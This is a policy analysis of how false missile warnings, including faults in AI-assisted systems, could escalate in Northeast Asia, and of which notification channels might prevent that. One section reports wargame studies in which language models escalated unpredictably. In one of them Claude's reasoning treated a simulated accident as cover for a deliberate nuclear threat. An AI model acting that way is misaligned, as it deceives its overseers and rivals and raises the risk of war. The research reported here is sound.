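CNN's account relies on anonymous sources, four of whom described the move to intercept the ship. CNN could not establish what the cargo really was or which chatbot the analyst had used. One source thought the report "almost started a war", and War on the Rocks (2026), an American security publication, repeats that judgement. It may be too strong, since boarding the ship would not necessarily have led to war. The incident still matters for missile warning because, once the finding was in the usual format, its readers could no longer tell that it came from a chatbot.

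The people who chose the target in the Minab school strike missed existing information that the building was a school. Investigators found that an analyst's note had identified it correctly, and that the military's systems did not exchange data properly, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Suppose American network defenders notice odd traffic on the data link between two command centres. They would tell their superiors, who might tell Tokyo or Seoul through the cyber channel with that ally. Meanwhile, the missile-warning officers would keep trusting the link. The three-way cyber group could do little until somebody suspected North Korea.

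A broken communications link can produce a false warning of attack even if no one has broken into it. On 3 June 1980, screens at American command posts showed changing numbers of incoming Soviet missiles because a faulty chip in a communications computer was putting 2s where there should have been zeros. Bomber crews started their engines before officers confirmed that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

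**The command post** By now several headquarters are reacting, and each treats the others' reactions as evidence. An officer in Japan who learns that American forces in South Korea have raised their readiness may take this as confirmation that there is a missile, even though the Americans are only responding to the same radar track.

An alarm can also start inside a command post. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers contacted the warning sites directly, found no sign of missiles and ended the alarm in about six minutes.

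The last missing fact is whether North Korea fired anything, and the Panmunjom line is the only standing channel for asking its army. Even if someone answered, the allies would have to decide whether to believe the answer.

People can also add errors as they pass a warning on. On 4 April 2009, while Japan was waiting for a rocket launch that North Korea had announced, a Japanese radar picked up a false trace. An air force officer reported the trace and mistakenly added that an American satellite warning had come in too. The government announced a launch that had not happened and withdrew the announcement about five minutes later.

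In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the crews. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, and his nuclear briefcase was activated before the crews saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

Most of these alarms ended quickly and none led to an attack, which counts against the more frightening accounts of nuclear warning. In the American cases, officers could check a source within their own military that the fault had not affected. In the Korean incident, that source may belong to another country or to officials in another domain.

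### When a second alert adds nothing

A second alert is much weaker evidence if it comes from the same bad data as the first. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real warning system.

Suppose an attack is under way during 1 in every 1,000 checks a sensor makes. The sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other checks. In a million checks there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give 9,990 false alarms on the 999,000 checks without an attack. Only about 9% of its 10,980 alerts would therefore be real.

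With a second, independent sensor, both would report about 980 of the 1,000 attacks but would give a false alarm together only about 100 times. When both raise an alert, the chance of a real attack is therefore about 91%. If the same corrupted source feeds both sensors, however, every false alarm appears on both and the chance is still about 9%.

| What the officer sees | Chance that the attack is real |
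|---|---|
| One alert | 9% |
| Two alerts from independent sensors | 91% |
| Two alerts from the same corrupted source | 9% |
| Two alerts, when a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a shared source | 48% |
| One alert, while a second sensor is working and reports nothing | 0.1% |
| One alert, while a second sensor is out of order | 9% |

As the 48% figure shows, even if the two sensors were independent nine times out of ten, a double alert would still be wrong about half the time.

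The last two rows describe the Korean incident. If the satellite is working and has detected nothing, that offsets the radar alert, and an attack is no more likely than it was before the alert. If the satellite is faulty, the lack of a detection is not evidence either way, and the chance of an attack is about 9%, or 90 times higher. The two situations could look identical on the radar officer's screen. A notice that the satellite had failed would let the officer distinguish them, although in this case it would make the officer more worried.

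A crisis makes all of these alerts more persuasive. If officers already believe the chance of an attack is 1 in 10, a single alert from the same sensor should logically raise their estimate to 92%, but the alert could still be a fault.

The table simplifies real warning. Sensors detect launches, and most North Korean launches are tests, so even a confirmed missile is much less likely to be an attack than the table suggests. Governments also do not publish their systems' error rates. The arithmetic can still help assess a proposed arrangement, because it shows that officers need to know where an alert came from as well as how many screens it appears on.

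### How a false alert could spread

Ariga identifies three pressures that could turn such an alert into a wider crisis: speed, uncertainty and spillover between domains.

AI-assisted processing can flag an anomaly and pass it up the chain in seconds, so leaders may feel they have to act before anyone has checked it. Uncertainty makes this worse, and someone can undermine a warning system just by creating a little doubt about its data. Even after engineers confirm that the data are bad, commanders have to work out whether anyone caused the error deliberately.

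Spillover happens when the response takes place in another domain. In one of Ariga's examples, a small conventional clash leads one side to attack the other's command networks. Japan's upgraded Type 12 missile can receive new target data by satellite while in flight, so an attack on satellite communications could weaken Japan's ability to strike back. A commander who feared such an attack might want to fire sooner.

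James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment makes the nuclear version of this argument in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). He starts with a conventional war in which one side attacks satellites, radars or communications that its opponent uses for both conventional and nuclear operations. American infrared satellites, for example, warn of nuclear attack but also help missile defences find conventional missiles, so China would have an ordinary military reason to disable them in a war over Taiwan.

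Acton describes three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear use. In the first, Washington mistakes the loss of its satellites for preparation for a nuclear strike. In the second, a government plans to limit the damage of a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles, but fears it will soon lose the sensors it needs to do so, and acts while it still can. In the third, a government fears being disarmed because it expects to lose control of its nuclear forces, so it may use them early or threaten to.

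Official policies make this a practical concern. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead Washington to consider a nuclear response. North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system of its nuclear forces. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, warn that AI could also help conventional missiles find and hit mobile nuclear launchers, giving the state that owns the launchers a reason to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis.

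Acton's argument concerns deliberate attacks during a war, whereas the Korean incident starts with an unexplained fault in a tense week, so his reasoning applies only if leaders believe that somebody caused the fault. Entanglement could also make an attacker more careful, since disabling a satellite that supports nuclear forces is obviously dangerous. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, because no country has yet destroyed another's satellite in a war. Nivedita Raju and Wilfred Wan therefore reason from how states use their satellites and what might follow an attack on them in their 2024 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which Ariga cites on this danger.

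### What language models do in simulated crises

No government has announced that it uses a large language model to process missile warnings. Such a model is more likely to enter a command post as part of a decision-support system. Researchers have tested what these models recommend, and some of the results are directly relevant to false alarms.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival states. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, to imitate a technical failure or an unauthorised action. Only the affected player was told, so opponents could not distinguish an accident from a deliberate move. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Claude's written reasoning sometimes described an accident as useful cover for a nuclear threat,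 which Claude then made deliberately. A real government might do the same, which is one reason a rival may not believe a report of a malfunction.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On Payne's scale, 125 marks nuclear signalling and 1,000 marks all-out nuclear war. The model's median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. None of the three models ever chose any of the eight concession options.

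The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. Half of the scenarios dealt with escalation. In those, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Nearly all of these were threats; every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Some governments rely more heavily on nuclear threats than others, so the gap between countries is not necessarily a bias.

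The inconsistency of the answers is more worrying for an alliance. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of these prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Headquarters in Seoul and Tokyo could therefore ask the same model about the same alert and get opposite advice, even without a malfunction or intrusion.

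The multiple-choice format also left out requests for more information, consultation with an ally and private messages to an opponent, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model would recommend these responses. Better channels would make them easier.

Other studies range from alarming to fairly mild. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that all five models they tested escalated, sometimes suddenly. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students in four political simulations, one of them about the United States, China and Taiwan. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. The models mostly cited stability and cooperation to justify their choices, but their actions became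 more severe in the second round, as did the students'.

Together, these are good reasons not to let a general-purpose language model recommend a response to a live missile alert. They are weaker evidence about how a real crisis would go, because developers have already replaced many of the models tested, a military would configure its own version, and a person would still have to accept the advice.

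That person may be a better safeguard than many critics assume. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy a target-identification task, then offered them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The cadets were less likely to trust the algorithm too much, and their trust was better calibrated overall. The whole survey took a median of 12 minutes and no lives depended on it, so it is weak evidence of how people would judge an algorithm's advice in the fourth minute of a missile alert.

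Kahn and colleagues also point out that distrust of automation can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes rejected correct output from its combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. They cite research in which people made more mistakes with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is a concern for missile warning because long periods of good performance may make officers less likely to question the rare bad track.

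Training might help an officer to doubt what the screen shows at the right moment, but the officer could not learn from training that a satellite had been faulty for 20 minutes.

### Most hacking and jamming has not led to war

Substantial evidence suggests that cyber and space incidents do not easily escalate. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found that only 20 had used cyber operations against each other, mostly in minor incidents. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, in *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), compared cyber attacks with physical fighting in Ukraine and Syria and found that the attacks had little or no effect on the violence.

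In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider also found that Americans were less willing to support escalation after a cyberattack than after other kinds of attack with similar effects. One likely reason is that cyber damage is often temporary and hard to attribute, so a government can respond quietly or not at all.

The study closest to the Korean incident is *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer. Their war game had 580 players and varied whether each team had a way into the rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Fear about their own vulnerability gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, which is fairly direct evidence against the simplest version of the escalation story. But players with a way into the rival's system became overconfident and planned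 more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams were more inclined to delegate or automate decisions, which would put more software between a warning and the use of a weapon.

Interference with satellite services has not led to war either. In spring 2016, North Korean jamming of GPS affected more than 1,000 aircraft and about 700 ships, according to South Korea, which responded with protests. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled thousands of modems on a commercial satellite network, including some in NATO countries. NATO did not retaliate militarily.

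None of these cases combined an unexplained failure in a nuclear power's warning system with the detection of a possible missile, so they cannot rule out the Korean scenario. But they suggest that governments usually look for a way to avoid escalating, and that any estimate of the danger should start low.

Ariga's caution about the gap between demonstrations and battlefield use applies here too, since much of the integration that governments in the region have documented consists of data links rather than AI. Ariga still thinks the trend matters, because leaders in a crisis will act on what they believe an opponent's systems can do. Whether the systems use AI also matters less because false alarms have had simpler causes. A training scenario caused one in 1979 and a faulty chip caused another in 1980, and the Korean incident could happen with ordinary radar software.

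An ambiguous alert is therefore unlikely to start a war, but officials could remove some of the ambiguity very cheaply. The satellite operators in the Korean incident had 20 minutes before the radar alert to send one sentence to Seoul and Tokyo. That would justify a standard message and a list of recipients, but not an expensive new organisation or one that required governments to share much more of their intelligence.

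## Learn from earlier agreements that covered more than one domain

In the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, Washington and Moscow agreed to tell each other immediately if they saw signs of interference with their missile-warning systems. Nearly the same message would have helped in the Korean incident. Over the next four decades they reached several more arrangements for preventing accidental war, some covering multiple domains and others only one.

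| Arrangement | What it covers | What triggers a message | Who sends it | Known use | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Nuclear accidents, missile warning, launches | An unexplained nuclear incident, interference with warning systems, or a planned launch towards the other country | Governments, by the leaders' hotline if urgent | No known notice of interference | In force |
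| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Ships and aircraft at sea | A dangerous encounter or a planned hazard | Crews and navies | Regular | In force |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | At first missile launches; later also conventional and chemical weapons | A notice that a treaty requires, or anything else a government wants to send | Duty staff in each capital | Thousands of messages a year | Operating |
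| Dangerous Military Activities Agreement, 1989 | Border crossings, lasers, command networks, areas of tension | Danger to forces operating near each other | Commanders on the spot; military chiefs through attachés | No known notice about command networks | US Navy instructions still covered it in 2021 |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, 2000 | Missile and space launches | A launch that either side's warning system detects | Officers of both countries in one building | None | Never opened |
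| Cyber extension of the centres, 2013 | Cyber incidents | An incident that could cause a dangerous misunderstanding | Duty staff in each capital | A few messages a year | Present use unclear |

### The duty to report interference

The 1971 agreement came out of the first talks on limiting strategic weapons. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a history of missile notifications, describes what each side wanted. Soviet negotiators asked for safeguards against unauthorised launches, joint action against attacks by third countries, and limits on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The Americans proposed that each side notify the other of unexplained nuclear incidents, interference with warning or command systems, and missile launches towards the other country. The agreement included notifications and a general promise to guard against unauthorised use, but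 no limits on submarines or aircraft.

Article 3 matters most for AI-assisted warning. It applies when warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The interference could come from a jammer, a damaged satellite or, today, a hacker, so this 1971 article already connects missiles, space and cyber.

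The article's weak point is the word "interference". Training data and a faulty chip caused the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, so American officials could reasonably think they had nothing to report. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to President Carter about the 1979 alarm after it became public. The Soviet alarm of 1983 fits the article better, because the system had reported objects that were not missiles, but Moscow kept it secret until the 1990s. A duty to report any serious loss of warning, whatever the cause, would have covered all three alarms, though reporting them would still have been embarrassing.

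The two governments could at least adjust the agreement later. In June 1985 they added a "common understanding" through the Standing Consultative Commission, a US–Soviet body that already met regularly to review arms treaties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*.

### Lasers and command networks

The 1989 US–Soviet agreement deals with what armed forces do when they operate close to each other. Military officers led the negotiations, which *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities* describes as a first for US–Soviet talks, and the two countries' top officers signed the agreement. It covers accidental border crossings, lasers that could blind people or damage equipment, harassment in an agreed "special caution area", and interference with command and control networks. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that it applied only to unintentional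 acts (*Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*).

The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations, 1990) defines interference as anything that hampers, interrupts or limits the systems used to control forces. This definition is broad enough to include a cyber intrusion, and Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* suggests the clause as a model for preventing cyber incidents. Personnel who detect interference "may inform" the other side's forces if they think those forces are causing it. If the other side finds that it is responsible, it must quickly stop. An annex supplies a standard phrase for reporting the problem and lists investigation as the proper response.

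Reports about networks are optional, but anyone who intends to use a dangerous laser near the other side's forces must try to notify them beforehand. The negotiators probably made the network reports optional because an opponent could learn from them that its jamming works. Reports of a blinded satellite or a corrupted AI system would raise the same worry.

The agreement would not have helped much in the Korean incident. It applies only in peacetime and to forces "in proximity" to each other, so it would not cover a hacker in another country. Its definition of aircraft excludes spacecraft. Apart from radio contact between units, the parties share information about incidents through defence attachés at their embassies, which suits an inquiry better than an emergency.

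The Incidents at Sea Agreement has a much better record, partly because the navies had an easier problem. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while making low passes over the carrier USS Essex off Norway. Negotiators later took less than seven months to agree on prohibited behaviour, special signals and a yearly review. Alberque and colleagues report that the navies have missed the review only in 1994, 2004 and 2014. They suggest the agreement has lasted because navies run it at some distance from politics.

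Cross-domain agreements need a way to report a problem before anyone understands it. When two ships nearly collide, both captains know it happened, and each navy can discipline its own crew. But an officer whose warning data looks wrong may not know whether anyone caused the problem.

### The centres that took on new work

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened on 1 April 1988, are the best example of a channel that spread to new domains. The United States runs one in the State Department in Washington, and Russia runs the other in the Ministry of Defence in Moscow. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how American staff work around the clock, translate messages as they arrive and pass them to the agencies that need them. Operators test the line every two hours.

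In 1983, US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed a broader role for the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, including a dialogue on nuclear doctrine and close contact during incidents of nuclear terrorism. Soviet negotiators insisted on a strictly nuclear role. The governments never intended the centres to manage crises, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. At first the agreement required only two types of notice, both about ballistic missile launches.

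Two provisions made it easy to add more kinds of message. Article 2 lets the governments change the list of notifications as they reach relevant new agreements, and a protocol lets either government send other messages as a display of good will. By the tenth anniversary, the American centre had handled 15,000 notifications under nearly 20 agreements, including agreements on conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons.

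The freedom to send unscheduled messages proved useful on 11 September 2001. American forces had gone on higher alert after the attacks, and the Pentagon's link with the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow the new alert level and say that it was not directed at Russia. In the Korean incident, Pyongyang and Beijing would have needed a similar explanation when a headquarters raised its readiness.

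In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the centres to cyber incidents, so that either government could use them to ask about an incident that worried it. Technical agencies would exchange data on malicious software separately, and senior officials would have a telephone line for a crisis. Erica Lonergan, a political scientist, recounts in War on the Rocks that Obama used the link on 31 October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. The link was meant mainly for misunderstandings, but Obama was using it to complain about a deliberate act.

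Extending a channel to a new domain is evidently much easier than persuading governments to use it there. The American centre handled only 26 cyber messages between 2017 and 2022, including those exchanged with members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, according to figures in Gottemoeller and Zhukov. Over the same period it handled nearly 13,000 under New START. The more likely reason seems to be that neither the Russian nor the American government wanted to discuss cyber operations it might have ordered. They may also have seen few incidents they considered dangerous, although hackers from both countries were active in those years.

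### The warning centre that never opened

The Joint Data Exchange Center would have dealt with false alarms more directly than anything else in the table. Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed in June 2000 to set it up in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work together, with 62 more Russians in support. Each side would supply launch data from its own warning system, including the time, the general type of missile, the direction and the expected point of impact.

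The centre would begin with long-range missiles and add others in stages. It would also report some launches by other countries, as well as falling spacecraft and experiments in space that could disrupt warning systems.

A Russian officer who saw an American missile on a screen could have checked whether independent American sensors had detected it too. The other arrangements would provide only a government's explanation. The Americans could have withheld data about a real attack, so the centre would have been most useful for identifying faults and launches by third countries.

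Russian and American officers had already tried a temporary version. Around New Year 2000, they watched warning data together in Colorado in case the millennium computer bug caused a false alarm.

Talks on the permanent centre stalled in 2001. The governments could not agree on funding, tax and legal liability, and George W. Bush cared more about missile defence. Russia refused to carry out a companion agreement on launch notices while the United States was developing missile defences with NATO in Europe. The Obama administration tried to revive the centre, but the effort ended after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

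NATO and Russia built a shared warning system for aircraft. From 2011, centres in Warsaw and Moscow could track a hijacked airliner by combining data from sites including Ankara, Kaliningrad and Bodø in Norway. NATO and Russia abandoned the system in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. But the 1988 agreement on missile launch notices, which has only six short articles, has survived the war in Ukraine.

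Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow, clearly defined agreements on a real security concern tend to last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. A narrow agreement can still cover more than one domain. The agreements of 1971 and 1989 each covered several and remained in place, though their most relevant clauses may never have been used. The joint centre dealt with little beyond missiles and space launches, but it needed a shared building, a large staff and a continuous supply of sensitive data, each of which gave the governments something to argue about. For Northeast Asia, a short duty to warn across four domains would probably be easier to maintain than a joint radar picture for missiles alone.

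### What made the extension to cyber possible

By 2013 Washington and Moscow already had staffed centres that could receive a message at any hour and get it to the right people, so they did not have to build anything or decide who would answer. In 1995, Norway's notice of its research rocket got no further than Russia's foreign ministry. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Moscow centre would have delivered it.

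Standard formats also helped. Staff can send a routine notice in an agreed format without asking a senior official to approve it, because the governments have in effect approved the format in advance. Under the 1987 agreement, each centre writes in its own language, and a fixed format helps the translator find the time and place quickly. The format also limits what a nervous official might reveal.

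The duty was narrow. A government that agreed to discuss cyber incidents through the centres did not have to admit responsibility, open its networks to inspection or accept new limits on its nuclear forces. The extension was therefore easier both to accept and to ignore.

Routine messages were just as important. In 2022 New START accounted for about 2,100 of the American centre's roughly 5,000 messages. This traffic gave both governments a reason to pay for staff and keep the equipment working, so a rare emergency message cost almost nothing extra. New START has since expired, and missile launch notices will not replace all of its traffic. The United States and China have never had such a treaty, so an incident channel between them could go unused for months, and nobody would know whether it still worked.

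### How far these models suit AI

In War on the Rocks, Lonergan argues that the planned US–China channel for AI incidents should be judged as a confidence-building measure. It would be unenforceable, and it would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of power. She is somewhat optimistic because Cold War rivals who shared a fear of accidental war did agree on such measures. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) complains of "a great deal of hype" about the technology.

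Lonergan also sees limits. Governments can easily abandon voluntary measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Negotiations can also become an end in themselves. AI adds difficulties because it is a general-purpose technology with civilian and military uses, which makes cheating hard to detect and governments reluctant to disclose what they have. It is also changing quickly, and nobody knows how much military advantage it will bring.

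Lonergan raises these features of AI mainly as obstacles to arms control. They matter less for a notice that a warning system has failed, because a state can send one without anyone counting models or inspecting a data centre. But states may still be reluctant to disclose information. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, which is about monitoring the training of advanced AI, argues that every additional assurance may expose something valuable. A rival told that a satellite has failed may suspect a trick and ask for proof, and the proof could reveal how the satellite works. Sending only the warning would be safer, even though the recipient may doubt it.

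AI also makes it harder to know who should send the notice. The 1989 procedure depends on a military unit being able to find out whether it is causing interference, but an autonomous cyber agent might cause interference without its own government noticing. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University have studied how such an incident could look like an attack on nuclear command systems, leaving leaders only minutes to judge it. Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems.

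A right to ask about an incident may be more useful than a duty to admit causing one, because the government that suffers the interference usually notices it first. Its question could prompt the other government to check its own systems. The 1971 agreement already allows either government to request information about an unexplained nuclear incident.

Companies are a further complication because a private supplier may be the first to learn that an update has damaged a military AI system. The superpowers' armed forces ran the missiles and radars covered by their agreements themselves. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* notes that the heads of AI companies personally make decisions with very wide consequences. A government can report a supplier's fault only if the supplier tells it, so military contracts would need to require suppliers to disclose faults.

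### Two superpowers and a crowded region

Unlike the United States and the Soviet Union, Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons or warning satellites of their own. If Beijing told Washington that it had accidentally disrupted an American satellite, Seoul would benefit only if Washington passed the message on. The 1989 agreement confirms a government's right to consult an ally about an incident on the ally's territory, but it does not require consultation, and it is unclear whether this provision would apply to a satellite.

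America's European allies responded to their exclusion by making their own agreements. France and Britain signed accident agreements with Moscow in 1976 and 1977, and many countries copied the rules on incidents at sea. North Korea signed a version of these rules with the Soviet Union in 1990, and Russia signed others with Japan in 1993 and South Korea in 1994. Bilateral agreements like these let governments adopt similar rules even if they refuse to meet as a group. However, linking every pair among seven governments would take 21 agreements, and a fault in one satellite could concern several governments at once. Apart from a working group in the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, the region has little experience with arrangements among more than two governments.

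Shorter distances also leave less time to communicate. A missile would have taken about half an hour to fly between the superpowers, but one could reach Seoul in about four minutes. Even a well-run centre might not translate and deliver a message in that time, though it could still help in the hours afterwards.

China has objected to the Incidents at Sea model because it implies hostility like that between the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States got around this objection in 2014 by helping to put many of the same signals into a voluntary code for navies across the western Pacific. China accepted the code but does not apply it to its coast guard.

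China has also accepted formal commitments with Russia, including an agreement on dangerous military activities. Their missile launch notification agreement covers only launches in certain directions and allows two launches a year without notice, according to Alberque and colleagues. Beijing might find similar exceptions reassuring in an agreement with Washington, because it probably worries that advance notice would show American intelligence where to look. China is also building an early-warning system, which gives it a growing interest in avoiding false alarms.

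Routine messages may be a harder problem. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the Chinese government as unused to communicating without constant oversight by senior officials. A duty officer in Beijing who needed approval for every message would be little use in a fast-moving incident.

India and Pakistan are a closer comparison than the superpowers, because they are nuclear-armed neighbours with short missile flight times. They have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every year since 1992, despite repeated crises. They also have military hotlines, a 2005 agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile tests and a 2007 agreement on nuclear accidents.

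On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace before crashing. The 2005 agreement does not cover cruise missiles. India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan, and publicly acknowledged the accident only about 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was deliberate. The yearly lists show that rivals can keep up a scheduled exchange for decades, but a cross-domain arrangement would depend on unscheduled warnings like the one India did not send. Officers would need permission in advance to send them.

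## Choose who takes part

Adding members to a cross-domain arrangement makes it more likely that one of them knows what happened, but only a small group can react in minutes. The serious options are the three allies alone, the United States and China, a regional body that includes North Korea, and the global forums that already discuss military AI.

### The three allies

The United States, Japan and South Korea already share missile-tracking data around the clock and exercise together, and the officials who would have to agree on a procedure meet. Ariga would build on these working-level ties because mid-level officials can keep working together when their leaders change or quarrel. Wolfsthal, Dalton and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *A Joint Set of Recommendations for Avoiding Nuclear Danger in Northeast Asia*, from a joint project of the Federation of American Scientists and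 Nagasaki University. They call closer ties among the three countries one of the best options for keeping the peace, and they want the allies to rehearse surprise events and to practise calming a crisis as well as escalating one.

In the Korean incident, nearly everyone who knew about the satellite, the fusion software and the data link would work for one of these governments or its suppliers. None of them would know whether North Korea had fired a missile or China had jammed the satellite. The allies could become much surer of what their sensors had recorded without knowing what the other side intended.

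The Quincy Institute's *The U.S.–Japan–South Korea Trilateral Partnership*, a 2024 brief from an American think tank that favours military restraint, raises the more serious objection that a three-way group built only for deterrence could make war more likely. Threats can discourage an attack, but a government also has to believe that it will be safe if it holds back. North Korea's leaders fear that Washington wants to overthrow them, and China's fear losing Taiwan for good. If allied plans feed those fears, Pyongyang has more reason to build weapons, Beijing has more reason to use force, and both have more reason to work with Moscow. The brief gives the launch-warning link as one example, because better tracking shows the allies more exactly where a missile came from and so gives them better targets for a pre-emptive strike or a counterstrike.

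The same would be true of a fault-reporting scheme, because removing bad tracks from the shared picture also improves targeting. The evidence for the larger claim is mixed. Russia and North Korea signed their defence treaty within months of the brief, and ISDP's *Digital frontline of East Asia security regime*, a 2026 commentary, describes China, Russia and North Korea as moving from a loose alignment to a coordinated one. But Russia needed ammunition for its war in Ukraine, and would probably have turned to North Korea whatever the allies did. The brief also warned that a progressive South Korean president would weaken the partnership, but the exercises have continued since one took office in June 2025.

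The Quincy Institute's remedies include dropping talk of pre-emption, scaling down exercises with nuclear-capable bombers and jointly reaffirming that the three governments do not support Taiwan's independence. Officials who handle radar faults cannot make those decisions, but they could publish their procedure. Wolfsthal and colleagues suggest that the allies release their own incident rules as a model and let China, North Korea and Russia join later. Publication would also let Beijing check that the scheme was about faults.

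If the allies regularly worked out what had gone wrong, but nobody told Beijing or Pyongyang that the resulting alert was only a precaution, the three-ally group would be failing even if its members got on well.

### The United States and China

The case for starting with the United States and China is that a war between them would be the region's worst, and that each would be a leading suspect if the other's satellites failed. Japan and South Korea also rely on American satellites, so if one failed, an honest answer from China about whether it was responsible could settle the question for all three governments.

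Two governments can also agree in private on things they dispute in public. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China's called for limits and close cooperation. According to CNews (2026), a Russian technology outlet, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed major powers of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly. That same month, the two governments held the first session of their new AI dialogue and announced a channel for AI incidents.

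The United States and China could then set an example for other countries. They appear to have notified each other before intercontinental missile tests, and Wolfsthal and colleagues want them to make this a standard practice and encourage others, including North Korea, to adopt it.

The disadvantage falls on Japan and South Korea. Many of these radars are on their territory, and some belong to them. A Chinese question about the American radar at Kyogamisaki is partly a question about Japan, and a frank American answer about a South Korean sensor could reveal secrets that Seoul had not agreed to release. Tokyo also has reason to worry about being surprised, because in July 1971 it learned of President Nixon's planned visit to China only shortly before the public did.

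Washington could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance with Tokyo and Seoul which short messages it may send to Beijing about shared systems, and by promising to tell them whenever it sends one. The arrangement would be at risk if either ally learned about a system fault on its own soil from a Chinese statement, or if Beijing answered calls only while relations were good.

Even a perfect channel to Beijing would leave out North Korea. China is its ally and main trading partner, but a Chinese duty officer might not know whether Pyongyang had launched anything.

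### A regional body with China, Russia and North Korea

Supporters of a regional body want it to include every government that might have information the others lack. Wolfsthal and colleagues count four nuclear-armed states that could be involved in a conflict in the region, plus two others whose advanced conventional forces could start a war, deliberately or not. A body that included all six would not depend on Washington to relay messages.

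The same six governments have tried this once. In the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, they agreed on 13 February 2007 to set up five working groups, including one on a "peace and security mechanism" for Northeast Asia. Russia chaired that group and circulated draft principles, but the group met only a few times and never established a working procedure. North Korea left the talks in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch, and both the talks and the working group ended.

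The group's main weakness was that it depended on a separate and much harder negotiation. When talks on dismantling North Korea's weapons collapsed, the effort to prevent accidents with those weapons collapsed too, although accidents had become no less likely. A new body should have no formal link to disarmament.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) runs two forums that could host such a body. The ASEAN Regional Forum, founded in 1994, has 27 members, including all of Northeast Asia's governments except Taiwan's. It has set up a directory of contacts for cyber incidents. The ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting-Plus includes the defence ministers of the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, but not North Korea's. Rivals can attend these meetings without appearing to make a concession, because ASEAN has invited them all.

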